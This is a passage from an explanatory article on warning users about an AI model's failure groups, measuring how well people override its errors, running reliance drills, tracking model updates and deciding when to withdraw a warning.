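The counts also allow an estimate of over-reliance. On the 65 readings where the model was wrong, clinicians made eight fewer correct diagnoses with it than they had alone. This figure is very uncertain because the readings come from only five photographs and clinicians always worked alone first.

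The second study seems to show people overriding a model far more successfully. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones fragile. A commercial AI tool was right on 75% of examinations, compared with about 90% in a published study of adults. These children look like a failure group, although the study had no comparison group of other children. In 86 cases where at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the tool, the radiologists were right 76 times.

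But the radiologists weren't overriding the tool, because they had given those answers at least eight weeks before they saw its output. The 86 cases also include only disagreements shared by most of the panel, and a majority is less likely to be wrong than one person. The figure of 76 in 86 shows that the radiologists could often find the right answer where the tool failed, whereas 33 in 104 is a measure of how individual clinicians did when they saw an answer and rejected it.

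Even accurate override records may not be comparable if one model is wrong more often than the other. Suppose a user catches half of a model's errors and rejects 10% of its correct answers on a task with two options. Out of 1,000 answers from a model that is 95% accurate, this user rejects 25 wrong ones and 95 correct ones, so only 21% of the overrides are justified. With a model that is 75% accurate, a user with the same skill rejects 125 wrong answers and 75 correct ones, so 63% are justified. A target for the share of justified overrides would therefore be unfair to people working with a more accurate model.

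In the fracture study's second round, radiologists saw the tool's output. The average radiologist marked 159 of the 206 fractures, down from 165 without the tool, while false alarms fell from 59 to 36. The tool seems to have made radiologists more cautious about reporting a fracture, so a warning that it misses fractures in these children might help them keep the ones they would have found alone. This conclusion depends on counting individual fractures, though. The share of images with a fracture that radiologists correctly identified rose from 86% to 90%.

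In the clerk's case, a useful record would include the model's answer, the final decision and, if the software asks for it, the clerk's own first answer. The employer should audit random samples of both accepted and rejected answers. Auditing only the rejections would show how many were justified, but not how many errors the clerk accepted, so the employer couldn't calculate the catch rate.

### Planting errors in daily work

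Errors may be too rare in daily work for an audit to find many. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, suggest *reliance drills*, in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to some of the AI's answers and records whether users reject those answers. Companies already run similar tests by sending staff fake scam emails.

Before a drill, the organisation chooses a mistake that users should be able to catch without the AI and assesses what would happen if they missed it. During the drill, it must be able to stop a wrong decision from taking effect. Afterwards, it checks for harm, explains the exercise to users and offers training to those who need it. Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a planted error, and the software would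 block the doctor from sending that draft.

Drills have several drawbacks. A planted error that nobody catches can do real harm, so in some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, organisations should run drills only in a separate training environment. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, or switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. They may also start to reject good answers.

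A drill that scores only planted errors would miss that last effect, because someone who rejects every answer would pass. The employer should also check how the same clerks treat correct answers. If the warning is about handwriting, the drill should probably include some errors on printed receipts too, to see whether clerks accept those more readily when there is no warning.

Planted errors also produce too few results to judge individuals. At a rate of one planted error per thousand claims, a clerk who handles 50 claims a day would see one a month, and a clerk who catches 70% of errors would miss the first one 30% of the time. Pooling results across staff makes them more useful. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they report no results.

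Planted errors need checking too. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience review an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had changed 34 of the ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later excluded eight because a reviewer couldn't have established from the video that the rating was wrong. For the remaining 26, reviewers told planted errors from sound ratings moderately well. Given one of each, they would agree less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had told reviewers that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its ratings, so people in ordinary work may do worse.

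### How a warning goes out of date

A warning applies to one model and one kind of input, and both can change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how a medical model can get worse without anyone altering it. A hospital may install new record-keeping software, a different population may move into the area, or news about a celebrity's illness may bring in patients who wouldn't otherwise have come. The clerk's model could similarly get worse if employees began photographing their receipts instead of scanning them.

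Updating the model causes a different problem, because users have learned what to expect from the old version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with an online game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Players judged whether objects were defective, and could either accept an AI's answer or use a safe option that earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The AI's errors followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares, that players could learn from feedback.

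Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update only removed errors, players did better. When it also introduced new kinds of errors, they did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn where it failed.

The researchers proposed measuring this with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

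A better model can still have a low score. One simple model for predicting deaths in hospital performed better overall after it was retrained on more data, but it kept only 40% of the old version's correct predictions. For a warning, the score is worth calculating separately for cases outside the failure group, because users will see new errors there without a warning.

A warning can also become harmful if the model improves on the group it covers. Suppose an update raises the model's accuracy on handwriting from 60% to 90%, but clerks still catch 70% of its errors and wrongly override 20% of its correct answers, as they did after the original warning. They will now get 79% of handwritten claims right, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. The warning, which used to add 16 correct decisions per hundred handwritten claims, now removes 11. At these rates, it does more harm than good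 once the model is over 78% accurate on handwriting.

Users may adjust on their own if they know the model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing of requests had settled with the old model but became more varied with the new one, much as it does when people first start using a model. These people chose to switch, though, whereas a clerk whose employer updates the model overnight may not know it has changed. The logs also don't show how much people relied on the answers.

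Telling users about every update would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, suggest that the developer measure the system's performance and other important properties when it is first deployed, repeat the measurements after each update, and tell users when the total difference from the first version passes a set threshold. Comparing each update with the first version catches small changes that add up. The developer needs to measure important groups separately, because overall accuracy can improve while results for one group get worse.

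Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a system that helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to another hospital. An update improves its overall performance but changes its advice for some older patients. Doctors would see a short notice on screen with the date and the age group affected, and could open a summary of the differences. Managers and auditors would receive fuller records, and the developer would keep proof that the hospital had received the notice. Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested such notices on users.

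### Re-measuring and withdrawing a warning

The employer could use the following procedure for the handwriting warning:

1. Keep a record of the model version, the definition of the group, the test results behind the warning and the accuracy at which it should be withdrawn, here 78%.
2. Measure the group again before every model update and whenever the source of the receipts changes. Do it at fixed intervals as well, perhaps every three months, because inputs can change without anyone noticing.
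3. Run the old and new versions on the same recent claims, chosen at random within each receipt type. Compare their accuracy inside and outside the group, separately for "within policy" and "outside policy" answers. Then look through the claims that only the new version gets wrong for a new failure group.
4. Keep the warning if the results are about the same, and correct its figures if they have changed but it still helps. Withdraw it if the new accuracy is clearly above the limit. If the new version gets 270 of 300 handwritten claims right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 93%, so withdrawal is justified.
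5. Change the on-screen warning and the training material when the new version goes live. An earlier change would leave clerks with the wrong advice about the old version.
6. Tell clerks directly that the old warning has ended. If it simply disappears from the screen, those who learned it in training may go on following it. The notice could say, "From today, the model reads about nine in ten handwritten receipts correctly. Please stop treating handwriting as a special case." Ask clerks to confirm that they have read it.
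7. Audit some handwritten claims over the next few weeks to see whether clerks have stopped rejecting correct answers.

If the model suddenly gets much worse on some type of receipt and clerks can decide those claims without it, the employer should withhold the model's answers on those receipts until it has measured the problem.

The table lists problems that may appear during a trial or in later use.

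| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks catch no more errors in the group | They can't judge these cases, or don't recognise the group | Test them without the model and ask them to sort mixed cases, then rewrite the warning or send the cases to a specialist |
| Clerks reject many correct answers in the group | They take "often wrong" to mean "always wrong" | State how often the model is right and name the detail to check |
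| Clerks reject correct answers on similar-looking cases | The description is too broad | Define the group more precisely and teach borderline examples |
| Clerks reject correct answers on ordinary cases | The warning has lowered their trust in the whole model | Give the model's accuracy outside the group too |
| Clerks accept more errors outside the group | They treat a missing warning as an all-clear | Look for other failure groups and explain that unmarked answers can be wrong |
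| Accuracy rises in the trial but falls in use | The trial contained too many errors | Reweight the results and measure the loss rate again at the usual error rate |
| Most overrides turn out to be wrong | The model is rarely wrong, or clerks judge its answers poorly | Audit accepted and rejected answers to calculate the catch and loss rates |
| Clerks ignore a warning that used to work | The model has improved, or too many warnings appear | Measure the group again, then withdraw or narrow the warning |
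| Clerks keep rejecting answers after the warning has ended | They still remember the old advice | Tell them what changed and let them practise with the new version |
| Errors suddenly increase on one type of case | The model or its inputs have changed | Withhold answers there if clerks can manage alone, and measure the group again |
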